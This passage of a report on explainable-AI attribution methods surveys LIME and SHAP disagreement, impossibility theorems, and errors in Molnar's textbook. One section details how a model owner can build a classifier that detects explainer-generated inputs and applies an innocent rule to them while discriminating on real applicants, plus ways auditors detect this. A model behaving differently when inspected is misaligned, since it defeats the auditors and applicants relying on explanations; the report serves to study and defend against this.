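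They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Every linear model has an error of at least d somewhere, where d is the smallest maximum error a linear model can have. So for any explanation, however accurate it is near Ana, there is a neighbourhood where it fails by that much. The theorem rules out a method that is best everywhere. It helps less with choosing between LIME and SHAP in practice, because the bad neighbourhood may contain no applicant who resembles Ana.

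Their experiment is more directly relevant to that choice. They explained 100 predictions of a network that estimates life expectancy, then altered the features that each method had ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. Which methods did best depended largely on how they altered the features. When they set those features to zero, the methods that multiply by the input did best. When they added small random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

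For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover a linear model's weights. That is good advice for someone who wants to know how the model behaves near an input. But a loan officer who wants to compare Ana with other applicants needs the last row of the table, and following the recommendation would lead them away from it.

Two further choices cause conflicts. The first is masking, the way a method fills in a missing feature, and *GRANITE*, discussed below, traces some of the conflicts to it. When a method keeps Ana's income but masks her debt, it can draw replacement debt values from all applicants or only from applicants with similar incomes. In the second case, the attribution to income also includes the effect of what her income indicates about her debt. The second choice is how to divide joint effects. The Shapley rule split the 16 points of Ana's joint effect evenly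 between income and debt. Occlusion would count all 16 points toward each feature, giving −26 and −20, a total of −46, although her score is only 30 points below average.

### Different questions, or errors?

Neely and colleagues argue that disagreement between explanation methods does not discredit them, because several different rankings can be equally faithful to a model. In their view, low agreement shows only that the methods are not interchangeable. They were responding to a habit in language research of judging a new explanation method by how well it correlates with older ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* goes further and calls it strange to expect a plain gradient and KernelSHAP to agree, since they compute different quantities. Its protocol is to check that both methods explain the same output and the same features, then compare their baselines and their ways of removing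 features, then measure each method's approximation error. It counts a conflict as substantive only if it remains after these steps.

This reply is right about most of the pairs in these studies, but it doesn't explain every disagreement. Neely and colleagues also compared Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, two fast approximations from the SHAP family, and found an average tau of only 0.28. If both are supposed to estimate the same Shapley values, at least one estimates them badly. The reply is also little help to a user whose software labels a chart "feature importance" without stating what the chart measures.

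*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) addresses disagreement by changing the model, letting developers control during training how much explainers disagree. That may produce models that are easier to explain, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which compares ways to alter radar images used for flood detection, notes that methods can agree closely and all be wrong. *GRANITE* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree. The bank could then report one explanation for applicants with low debts and another for the rest. *XALIGN* (2026) treats conflicts as clues to the model's behaviour and offers a visual tool for comparing attributions with rule-based explanations.

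The choice of model is another source of conflict, and none of these removes it. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models across 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could get substantially different attributions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, but not between models of different types. The bank could replace its decision trees with a linear model, give Ana the same answer, and show her a different main reason for it.

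*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares the metrics available for tabular data and finds that they conflict as well. Users therefore can't simply use a metric to pick the most faithful explanation, the approach two of the 14 practitioners proposed.

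## How can a biased model be made to look fair to LIME and SHAP?

A score of 0 for age next to Ana's application doesn't prove that the bank's model ignores her age. The bank could get that score without tampering with LIME or SHAP, by building into its model the disguise that Slack and colleagues published in 2019.

### How the disguise works

Making a biased model look fair relies on the unrealistic records that LIME and SHAP create when they treat columns as independent. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) plots COMPAS defendants together with LIME's altered copies, and the two groups are clearly distinguishable.

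A model can exploit that difference. Slack and colleagues' disguised model applies a biased rule to records that look like real people and an innocent rule to records that look as if the explainer generated them. LIME and SHAP then mostly describe the innocent rule, since it produced most of the answers they collected. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during the tests.

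### What the experiments found

Slack and colleagues wrote a deliberately crude biased rule for each of three datasets. For COMPAS, the rule rated defendants as high risk if they were African American. For German Credit, it rated men as good customers and women as bad ones. For Communities and Crime, which describes about 2,000 American communities, it predicted little violent crime wherever the white share of the population was above average. The unbiased rules used a decoy feature unrelated to race or gender, which for two of the datasets was a column of random numbers.

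Such crude rules avoid the problem that nobody knows the true explanation of a prediction. The biased rule uses only one feature, so an explanation that ranks another feature first is wrong about how the model treats real people.

Without the disguise, both methods ranked the sensitive feature first. With it, 91–100% of LIME's explanations ranked another feature first, as did 84–100% of SHAP's when there was one decoy. With two decoys, only 67–71% of SHAP's did. One likely reason is that completeness makes two decoys share the same total credit, so any credit the sensitive feature still gets can more easily exceed either decoy's share.

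SHAP was also harder to fool because its altered inputs are more realistic. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, rebuilt the attack. Their switch distinguished real records from LIME's altered ones with 99% accuracy, but from SHAP's with only 71–85%. When the switch mistakes a real applicant for an altered input, the bank applies the innocent rule instead of the biased one. In Slack and colleagues' experiments, the models built to deceive SHAP agreed with the biased rule on only 75–91% of real cases, so the owner had to give up some of the discrimination to hide the rest. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), therefore overstates the result in reporting that the attack comprehensively deceived both methods with minimal loss of accuracy.

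Chauhan and colleagues repeated the COMPAS experiment, mostly with the original code, and got nearly identical results. They also varied the quality of the switch, measured by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. LIME resisted the attack until the switch scored about 0.75, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to decline at about 0.5, but gradually. LIME is therefore more vulnerable than SHAP to a good switch but less vulnerable to a mediocre one.

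These percentages describe individual explanations, and auditors usually read many. In Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's rerun of the attack on COMPAS, SHAP still ranked race first for 43% of defendants. That would alarm any regulator who read a few dozen explanations, but it wouldn't help a defendant who saw only one explanation, from the other 57%. LIME never ranked race first in the same test, so reading more of its explanations would not have helped.

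### Repairs

The obvious fix is to make the altered inputs more realistic. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja give the example of a large house. When SHAP hides its price, the usual method fills in prices from the whole dataset, which produces large houses at very low prices. They instead used data generators, programs that learn which values tend to occur together and so mostly give a large house a high price.

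Their test was demanding because they also let the model's owner use the same generator to prepare the disguise. The table shows how often each method ranked the sensitive feature first, with one decoy and the generator that worked best overall, which is based on decision trees.

| Dataset | LIME, usual sampling | LIME, realistic sampling | SHAP, usual sampling | SHAP, realistic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
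| COMPAS | 0% | 100% | 43% | 20% |
| German Credit | 0% | 92% | 10% | 0% |
| Communities and Crime | 0% | 0% | 18% | 0% |

The repair works for LIME on two datasets. It fails on Communities and Crime, probably because many of that dataset's columns are population shares that must add up to 100%. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the generators don't reproduce this constraint, while the switch detects it.

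SHAP looks worse after the repair than before it. It still mixes generated values with real ones, so the combinations can remain implausible. But the table doesn't show that the repair also made the model discriminate much less, although the owner could still hide the discrimination that remained. The switch has more trouble telling realistic inputs from real cases, and on COMPAS the biased rule decided only 43% of real cases, compared with 80% under the usual sampling.

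The auditor also benefits from using a generator the model's owner didn't expect. When the owner had prepared for the usual version of SHAP and the auditor used the tree-based generator, SHAP ranked race first for 93% of COMPAS defendants. On the other two datasets, it detected the bias in only about a quarter of cases.

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) reviews several other repairs. One draws SHAP's replacement values from people similar to the applicant. Another lets users specify which alterations LIME may make, though Carmichael and Scheirer point out that an expert must write these constraints by hand. A third uses "knockoffs" as replacements, which are artificial values that keep the statistical relations between columns. Chauhan and colleagues multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The product resists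 a weak switch longer than SHAP does, and its performance declines more gradually than LIME's against a strong one. But they tested it only against models built to fool LIME or SHAP separately, and they acknowledge that a fair test needs a model built to fool the combination.

Carmichael and Scheirer try to detect the disguise instead. Their auditor has a set of real cases and sees only the model's final decisions. For each altered input, the auditor finds the most similar real cases and checks whether the model decided them the same way. A disguised model applies one rule to real inputs and another to altered ones, so its decisions on altered inputs differ from those on similar real cases more often than its decisions on real inputs do.

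The test caught every disguised model without a false alarm when the threshold was between 0.00 and 0.12 for SHAP and between 0.11 and 0.12 for LIME. The range for LIME is so narrow because its inputs are strange enough to make undisguised models look disguised too. An auditor has to choose the threshold without knowing which models are disguised, so the perfect score for LIME is less reassuring. Carmichael and Scheirer also computed the explanations without the suspicious inputs, and race reappeared in them on COMPAS.

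### Who needs to worry about a dishonest owner?

Engineers debugging their own model have no reason to disguise it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call such settings cooperative, because those who give an explanation and those who receive it want the same thing. A refused loan is an adversarial setting, because Ana may want to contest the decision and the bank would like an explanation that she cannot contest. The attack therefore matters little for debugging, the most common use of these scores, but a great deal for regulators, courts and applicants.

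Bordt and colleagues also argue that an auditor in an adversarial setting shouldn't rely on the explanations. An auditor needs permission to query the model to check whether an explanation reflects it, and with that permission can test the decisions directly. This advice is right for Slack and colleagues' models. Counting the COMPAS model's decisions by race would have exposed its bias without LIME, SHAP or a repaired version of either. Counts are less conclusive when the bias is partial, since groups can also differ in ways that a lender may lawfully consider. Bordt and colleagues say more research is needed on what an auditor can establish through queries alone.

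A bank may not need a hidden switch to disguise a biased model, because it can choose among explanation methods and settings. With SHAP, it can also choose the people with whom it compares the applicant. In a toy example with two groups, comparing a person with their own group instead of with everyone moved almost all the attribution from one feature to the other. An inspector who reads the source code could find a hidden switch, but it's much harder to prove that a bank chose a defensible comparison group for a bad reason.

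### The same weakness in honest models

Slack and colleagues' result also matters to people who trust the model's owner, because the attack exploits a weakness that exists even without an attacker. LIME and SHAP base their scores partly on what a model does with records unlike any in the data. An honest developer usually doesn't know how the model behaves on such records, since it wasn't trained on any.

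Suppose half of a bank's applicants are 25 years old with 3 years of work experience, and the other half are 60 with 38 years. Model A refuses everyone over 50. Model B refuses everyone with more than 30 years of experience. The two models make the same decision about every applicant in the data, and training could have produced either. The approval rate is 50%, so the model's output for a refused applicant is 50 percentage points below average. SHAP has to divide that difference between age and experience.

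| Model | Missing values from all applicants | Missing values from matching applicants |
|---|---|---|
| A (uses age) | Age −50, work 0 | Age −25, work −25 |
| B (uses years of work) | Age 0, work −50 | Age −25, work −25 |

In the middle column, SHAP fills in a missing value from any applicant, so it also queries the models about 60-year-olds with 3 years of work. The data contain no such people, but the models disagree only about them, so they account for the whole difference between the two explanations. A bank that didn't want age to appear in its explanations could pick Model B and still refuse exactly the same people.

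In the last column, SHAP fills in missing values only from applicants who match the known ones. The two versions differ in the payout v(S) that they give to a set of features S:

- All applicants (marginal): v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]
- Matching applicants (conditional): v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

f is the model, x_S is the applicant's values for the features in S, X is a random applicant, and X_rest is the random applicant's values for the other features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that the two payouts agree when the features are independent and otherwise lead to different Shapley values.

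A disguise cannot work when SHAP uses exact conditional values, because SHAP then never runs the model on impossible people. But Model A's explanation now gives half the credit to years of work, a column the model never uses. That may suit someone who wants to know how refused applicants differ from the rest, but it would mislead an engineer looking for the column that the code uses. Conditional values are also hard to estimate when there are many columns, because few real applicants match on all the known columns.

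This weakness may partly explain why Thackshanaramana found different attributions for models with identical predictions. Bordt and colleagues saw a similar difference between two models trained on a diabetes dataset, and they say queries outside the data are one cause.

A teacher can use Slack and colleagues' paper as a warning about dishonest developers or as evidence about how LIME and SHAP work. Molnar's sentence on the attack gives only the warning, while SLDS LMU's *LIME Pitfalls* lists unrealistic sampling and hidden bias as separate problems. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) connects the two by treating the attack as a consequence of querying the model on points away from the data. The warning alone could leave students thinking that an honest developer's explanations are safe. They also need to learn to ask where the replacement values came from and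 which columns depend on one another.

In *Post Hoc Explanations For ML*, a lecture on his own research, Slack (2022) covers the attack, then discusses honest uses of LIME. He compares two explanations of the same input, one from 200 altered copies and one from 2,000, to show how much the result depends on sampling. He proposes reporting each score with a range of uncertainty, which narrows as the number of copies grows. Readers can use the range to judge whether LIME has used enough copies, but not whether the copies resemble real people. If the model is disguised, more copies of the same kind would only make the misleading score look more certain.

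## What do the impossibility theorems rule out, and what do they leave possible?

An impossibility theorem starts from properties that an attribution method has by design and proves that no method with those properties can do a certain job. Better sampling can repair some failures of attribution methods, but it cannot repair this kind. The central ideas of these proofs are short, and following them is usually easier than deciding whether anyone needed the method to do that job.

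### What a score reveals about small changes

Bilodeau and colleagues, who published the journal version of their theorem in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, ask how a prediction changes if one feature goes up or down a little. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The plain gradient and LIME are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them.

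Even in a model with one feature, an attribution score that satisfies completeness doesn't show whether the prediction f is rising or falling at x. The score must equal f(x) minus the average prediction, so if f(x) is 1 and the average is 0.5, the score is 0.5 in either case.

Suppose three banks each use a model that scores applicants by income alone. The table gives each model's output at five incomes, in thousands of dollars, and each model is linear between those incomes. The applicant earns 50, and the baseline is two people who earn 20 and 80.

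| Model | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | Average of the baseline | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

A small raise would help the applicant at bank A and hurt them at bank B, yet income gets an attribution of +0.5 at both. The models at banks A and C are identical up to an income of 60, but the attribution has the opposite sign at bank C because that bank is generous to people who earn 80.

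The general proof likewise keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes the model elsewhere until the average produces a chosen attribution. If there are many features, the proof uses a model that ignores all but one, and linearity reduces the problem to the one-feature case. So for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model has both.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the attribution and must decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Specificity is the user's chance of being right about a rising model, and sensitivity is the chance of being right about a falling one, each for the worst model of its kind. The theorem is

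specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

No rule for reading the attributions can improve on the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity that guessing achieves. A coin toss has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each, and always answering "rising" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough, but linear models are not.

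The phrase "no better than random guessing" describes the theorem's worst case. It doesn't mean that half of all SHAP scores have the wrong sign, because the error rate in practice depends on the models and the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues give an average for one simple family, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They put the chance that the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign between 25% and 50%. For n = 2 and a baseline with mean 0 and mean square 0.6, it is about 30%. But a baseline of the single point 0.8 also meets their stated condition and gives a chance of only about 2%, so their range needs a further condition on the baseline.

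Their experiments are better evidence about practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and explained 20 test cases per dataset. To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output. Then they checked whether they could tell from the attributions if raising the feature beat lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

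SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image results matter less, because few people use a saliency map to learn how slightly changing one pixel would affect the output. The tabular results are a more serious problem for SHAP, since many practitioners choose it for that kind of data.

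Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the task and testing it directly. To find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature, one can change the feature at random within the range of interest and see whether the output moves. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to know whether a change of up to 0.05 in one feature can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random queries detect this with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, and never give a false positive. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. That is practical for most models of tabular data, but not for every pixel of a photograph. They also prove that the gradient is enough for very small changes.

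Defenders of SHAP can accept all of this but reject the task as a test of SHAP. Models A and B both score the applicant 0.5 above the average of the two people in the baseline, so +0.5 correctly describes how the applicant compares with them. SHAP can still divide the gap between one case and a stated reference group among the features. In a linear model, dividing a feature's SHAP score by the feature's distance from its average also gives the slope. For flexible models, the theorem rules out concluding from "income +0.5" that the applicant should earn more.

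### Whether a feature matters at all

An attribution of zero is just as easy to over-interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a measure of patient survival. Their theorem does not strictly apply to that study, because the proof requires features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either uses a rule or doesn't. But exact Shapley values can also mislead about yes-or-no features.

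*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. In banking terms, a model gives every applicant with a job a score of 1. Applicants without a job get 1.5 if they have a guarantor and −0.5 if they don't. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 0.75. The example concerns an applicant with both a job and a guarantor.

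| Order of joining | Job adds | Guarantor adds |
|---|---|---|
| Job, then guarantor | 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Guarantor, then job | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = +0.50 |
| Average | 0 | +0.25 |

The job alone determines this applicant's score, yet its Shapley value is zero. All the credit goes to the guarantor, which does not affect the score of anyone with a job. The calculation has no sampling error, so more computing power would not help.

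The general argument dates from *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, February 2023), which compared Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. For the applicant above, the only such set contains just the job, so the guarantor is irrelevant.

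Huang and Marques-Silva then went through all 65,536 functions that turn four yes-or-no features into a yes or a no. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. Each function has 16 inputs and one bad input is enough to count, so the share of inputs affected is much lower, about 10% by their own totals. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, also counted the worst case, in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score, and found it in fewer than 0.2% of inputs. In models built from six small benchmark datasets, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 3% to 59% of inputs, depending on the model.

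Approximating Shapley values adds a separate error. On those six models, the SHAP software put the features in the same order as the exact Shapley values in only 3.5% of 3,200 cases. Matching the whole order of six to ten features is a demanding test, but the result means that a misleading score from the software may come from the approximation rather than the Shapley rule.

An obvious reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, anticipate this reply and point to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so that the prediction flips. They prove that a minimal set of changes that flips a prediction never includes an irrelevant feature. This is a good answer for someone who wants to know what would have changed the outcome, but it doesn't show that the Shapley calculation is wrong about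 what it measures, which is how much each fact moves the expected score as the facts come in. Someone who knows nothing else about the applicant should raise their estimate from 0.75 to 1.25 on learning that there is a guarantor.

A defender can also question the definition of relevance. It requires a guarantee over every combination of values, so a feature could count as relevant only because of how the model treats impossible applicants. A similar weakness lets a dishonest bank fool SHAP. The counts also treat all inputs as equally likely, although some kinds of applicants are more common than others.

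The critics have since narrowed their objection. In February 2023 they thought a new definition was unlikely to both respect relevance and be quick to compute, even for a class of models whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed quickly. *The Explanation Game* (2025) still recommends giving up existing SHAP scores where rigour matters most, but it keeps the Shapley rule and changes the value given to each set of features. Létoffé and colleagues likewise blame the use of the average prediction as that value, and base theirs on sufficient sets. To see how this helps, suppose a set has value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. The job then gets a score of 1 and the guarantor gets 0.

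The teaching has moved in the same direction. Marques-Silva included a unit on the "myth of Shapley values" in a 2024 summer-school course. His conference slides from July 2026, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, are subtitled "From SHAP to nuSHAP". The remaining claim, that ordinary SHAP scores do not reliably identify the features that decide a prediction, is well supported. The scores can still describe how a prediction differs from an average.

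### Advice that has to jump

An applicant may want an attribution method to tell her what to change, and she might reasonably expect it to give similar applicants similar advice. Fokkema and colleagues prove that a method can't always do both. Their running example is a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background.

Let x be the brightness of the background minus the brightness of the face. Suppose the site requires a difference of at least 20 in either direction, and a user can shift the background by at most 30. At x = −12, darkening the background works, since it can lower x to −42, but brightening it can raise x only to 18. At x = 12, only brightening works. In between, at least one direction always works, and at x = 0 both do.

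An attribution gives recourse if its sign points in a direction that works. It must therefore be negative at −12, positive at 12, and never zero in between, because a zero doesn't indicate a direction to someone who has one that works. The paper defines robustness as continuity, meaning that the attribution never jumps as x changes. But a continuous attribution that is negative at −12 and positive at 12 must be zero somewhere in between, so it can't be robust and also give recourse at every point.

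SmoothGrad avoids the jump, but its attribution can be zero at x = 0, where the face and the background are equally bright. For example, if the model's output is x², SmoothGrad gives 2x. In one of the paper's examples with real pictures, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat maps for a rejected photograph, and the user could not learn from any of them how to fix it.

The theorem shows that for almost any way of measuring what the user gains, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method offers both recourse and robustness. Not every model need have this conflict between recourse and robustness, but it appears whenever some people must move one way, their neighbours must move the other way, and those in the middle can move either way. Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most non-trivial models, including decision trees and neural networks. The exact points where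 the best direction switches may be rare, but everyone close to such a point is nearly identical to someone who gets the opposite advice.

In practice, the easiest premise to give up is that the advice must be a single direction of change. The website could tell the user to make the background either darker or lighter. Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting sets of options like this, which are easier to keep stable than a single choice.

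A developer could also accept explanations that change abruptly from one person to the next. A counterfactual explanation may do this, but it shows the nearest input that would get the desired decision, so it always gives recourse when recourse is within reach. Fokkema and colleagues put recourse first if they have to choose, which seems right because Ana gains more from advice that works than from advice that matches her neighbour's.

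The conflict doesn't arise for some models. If the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it, the nearest accepted input is unique and changes continuously with the person's details. A linear credit model has this property. The theorem also doesn't rule out using attributions for debugging, since engineers doing that aren't asking what an applicant should do.

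### Two copies of the same column

All of these results concern the explanation of one fixed model, but banks retrain their models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask whether a ranking of features can survive that. They want it to have three properties:

- It is faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature first.
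- It is stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training process might produce.
- It ranks every pair of features, with no ties.

The paper calls the third property "complete", but it has nothing to do with completeness, the requirement that attributions add up.

Suppose the bank's table contains annual salary and monthly salary, which carry the same information. One training run produces a model that uses only annual salary. Another run, with a different random seed, produces a model that uses only monthly salary. The two models make identical predictions. A faithful ranking puts annual salary first for the first model and monthly salary first for the second. A stable ranking must be the same for both models. If it also has no ties, it must place one salary column above the other, which makes it unfaithful to one of the models.

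The core theorem assumes only that, for any two features in a correlated group, one model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. The features don't have to be exact copies. Caraker and colleagues call this assumption the Rashomon property, and they proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem is stated for a feature's importance across a whole model, but the same argument works for scores on a single prediction if their order also reverses between models.

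Such reversals are common. Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. Here the explanation method stays the same and the model changes, so this problem is different from disagreement between methods.

The paper's numerical formulas need more caution than its theorem. For gradient-boosted trees, it derives that the favoured feature in a correlated pair gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the score of the other, where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.9 that is about 5.3, but the ratio was 1.3 in the paper's experiment, which counted how often trees of depth three split on each feature. The Lean proof shows that the formula follows from axioms about how trees choose features, but not that real software obeys those axioms. Caraker and colleagues treat the formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

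Teachers should also avoid the paper's one-line summary of Bilodeau and colleagues, that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, because SHAP has both properties. The theorem is about what methods with both properties fail to reveal.

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up the third property. A developer trains at least 25 models with different seeds, averages their attributions, and reports a tie when the difference between two features is too small to distinguish from noise. Their test statistic is

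Z = mean difference / (standard deviation of the difference / √M),

where M is the number of models. They treat a pair as unstable if Z lies between −1.96 and 1.96. In the salary example, the two columns would get about equal averages and the developer would report a tie.

For an engineer, though, stability is the wrong requirement. If the monthly column is corrupted, one of the two models will fail and the other will be unaffected. The engineer needs to know which column the deployed model reads, and an average over 25 models doesn't show that. Caraker and colleagues accept this distinction. They say SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for each model, and they offer the average as an explanation of what a class of models learns.

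Conditional SHAP would also give exact copies of a feature equal attributions within each model, but with the same drawback as for age and work experience. Caraker and colleagues argue that conditional SHAP does not generally avoid the impossibility when correlated features have equal causal effects.

The difficult case is a letter telling Ana why the bank refused her a loan. The letter should describe the model that made the decision, but a reason that depends on the random seed used in training looks arbitrary. Caraker and colleagues give the example of income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data and can swap places as the top reason when a lender retrains its model. If the model uses both, the letter can name them together without ranking them.

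## How did Molnar's Interpretable Machine Learning change across three editions?

Christoph Molnar started *Interpretable Machine Learning* as a side project while working as a statistician in clinical research, because he could find only scattered papers and blog posts on the subject. Molnar says on the book's home page that researchers have cited it thousands of times and instructors use it in their classes. He publishes it free online and keeps a dated changelog in its public repository.

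| Version | Date | Changes that bear on attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 21 November 2018 | A warning that Shapley values need independent features |
| 1.0 (first edition) | 21 February 2019 | Proofreading |
| 1.1 | 23 March 2019 | Small corrections |
| 2.0 (second edition) | 4 March 2022 | A SHAP chapter and the start of a section on neural networks |
| 3.0 (third edition) | March 2025 | Four new chapters, plus tip and warning boxes |

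In version 1.0, Molnar said that he concentrated on tabular data and dealt less with images and language. The first edition has chapters on LIME and Shapley values but none on SHAP or on interpreting neural networks. This report therefore does not grade it on the sanity checks, even though Adebayo and colleagues had published them four months earlier. The other three families of results did not exist yet.

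Molnar deserves some credit for the warning in version 0.7, which listed assuming that features are independent as a drawback of Shapley values a year before Slack and colleagues released their preprint. Their attack works because LIME and SHAP both make this assumption and so query the model about unrealistic people.

The passages on negative results are harder to date, because the changelog lists new chapters and corrected mistakes but not new citations. Molnar added the SHAP chapter and the neural network section between versions 1.1 and 2.0, which were almost three years apart. His passage on the sanity checks cites a paper from 2020, so he wrote its present form more than a year after the checks appeared. His sentences on hidden bias can't be older than November 2019, when Slack and colleagues posted their preprint. He also revised the web version between editions. The second edition's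 SHAP chapter eventually carried an advertisement for his SHAP book, which has a 2023 copyright line, so a sentence in that chapter may not have been there in March 2022.

The second and third editions get almost the same grades on the four-step scale. The grades cover the saliency and SHAP chapters of the second edition and the saliency, LIME, SHAP and overview chapters of the third.

| Family of results | Second edition | Third edition |
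|---|---|---|
| Sanity checks | Explained result | Explained result |
| Adversarial fooling | Caveat | Caveat |
| Disagreement | Caveat, by example only | Caveat, by example only |
| Impossibility theorems | No grade (published later) | Absent |

The low grades are a little surprising, because Molnar often explains the mechanism behind a failure. But he explains it elsewhere in the chapter and leaves the reader to connect the explanation to the failure.

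### The saliency chapter

The current saliency chapter, *Saliency Maps*, is nearly identical to the second edition's. In both, Molnar teaches the plain gradient (which he calls Vanilla Gradient), DeconvNet, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, applies three methods to three images, and ends with the limitations. For the third edition, he tidied the notation, moved a remark about choosing a reference image into a box, and added one new box.

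Molnar correctly reports the results of the sanity checks for four methods. He also lists gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad among the methods tested, but gives no results for them, so students don't learn that the result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the signs of the scores are counted.

A bigger gap is that Molnar never explains Guided Backpropagation. He mentions it as a step in Guided Grad-CAM and then as a method that failed. He had already covered both of its parts, the plain gradient's rule for inactive ReLUs and DeconvNet's rule for negative values in the backward signal. One more sentence would have defined it, and another could have explained that discarding the negative values pulls the map towards the input image.

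Nie and colleagues proved that last point for simple networks in 2018, and Molnar apparently knew of their paper. The source file for the second edition's saliency chapter lists it in the notes at the end, but the chapter never cites it. For the third edition, he moved the notes into a single bibliography, *References*, which includes neither this paper nor the one that introduced Guided Backpropagation.

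After describing the sanity checks paper, Molnar reports that *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, by Tomsett and colleagues, criticizes it. He correctly describes their finding that the metrics for evaluating saliency maps are inconsistent. But they tested the metrics, not the maps, so his conclusion that "we are back to where we started" doesn't follow.

With this mistake, Molnar takes back the one negative result that the chapter explains properly. The second edition misspelled "saliency metrics" as "caliency metrics" in the title of Tomsett and colleagues' paper. Molnar corrected the spelling in the third edition but did not change the argument. Real criticism of the sanity checks had appeared by then. In 2021, Yona and Greenfeld objected to the choice of images, and in 2022, Binder and colleagues objected to the scoring, but neither paper is in the third edition's bibliography.

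Molnar's passage on Kindermans and colleagues contains a contradiction. Kindermans and colleagues shifted every input by a constant and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same. Molnar says that the gradient is the same in both networks but that the explanations changed, and then lists the plain gradient as one of the three methods they studied. A plain gradient map consists of the gradient, so it can't change if the gradient doesn't. Kindermans and colleagues found that plain gradient maps stayed the same, while Integrated Gradients maps changed with some baselines.

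A student who relied on this passage would wrongly count the plain gradient among the methods that fail the test and would miss the practical lesson about Integrated Gradients, which is to report the baseline. Molnar says earlier in the chapter that the choice of reference image has a big effect on the explanation, but he doesn't mention this again when he discusses an experiment that demonstrates it.

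### "Compare multiple methods"

In the new box in the saliency chapter, Molnar warns that small changes to an image can produce very different maps even if the prediction stays the same. He then advises, "Always validate explanations with multiple methods to ensure robustness."

The warning is sound, and it summarises the work of Ghorbani and colleagues, whom Molnar cites just above the box, but the advice doesn't address it. Testing whether a map is stable under small changes requires making small changes to the image and running the same method again. Running three methods on the unchanged image tests only whether the methods agree. Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks worked on the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, so a reader who used all three could still get three fragile maps.

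Agreement between methods isn't good evidence that they are correct, and disagreement may be harmless. The comparison is useful if the reader first works out what each method measures, but the box omits that step.

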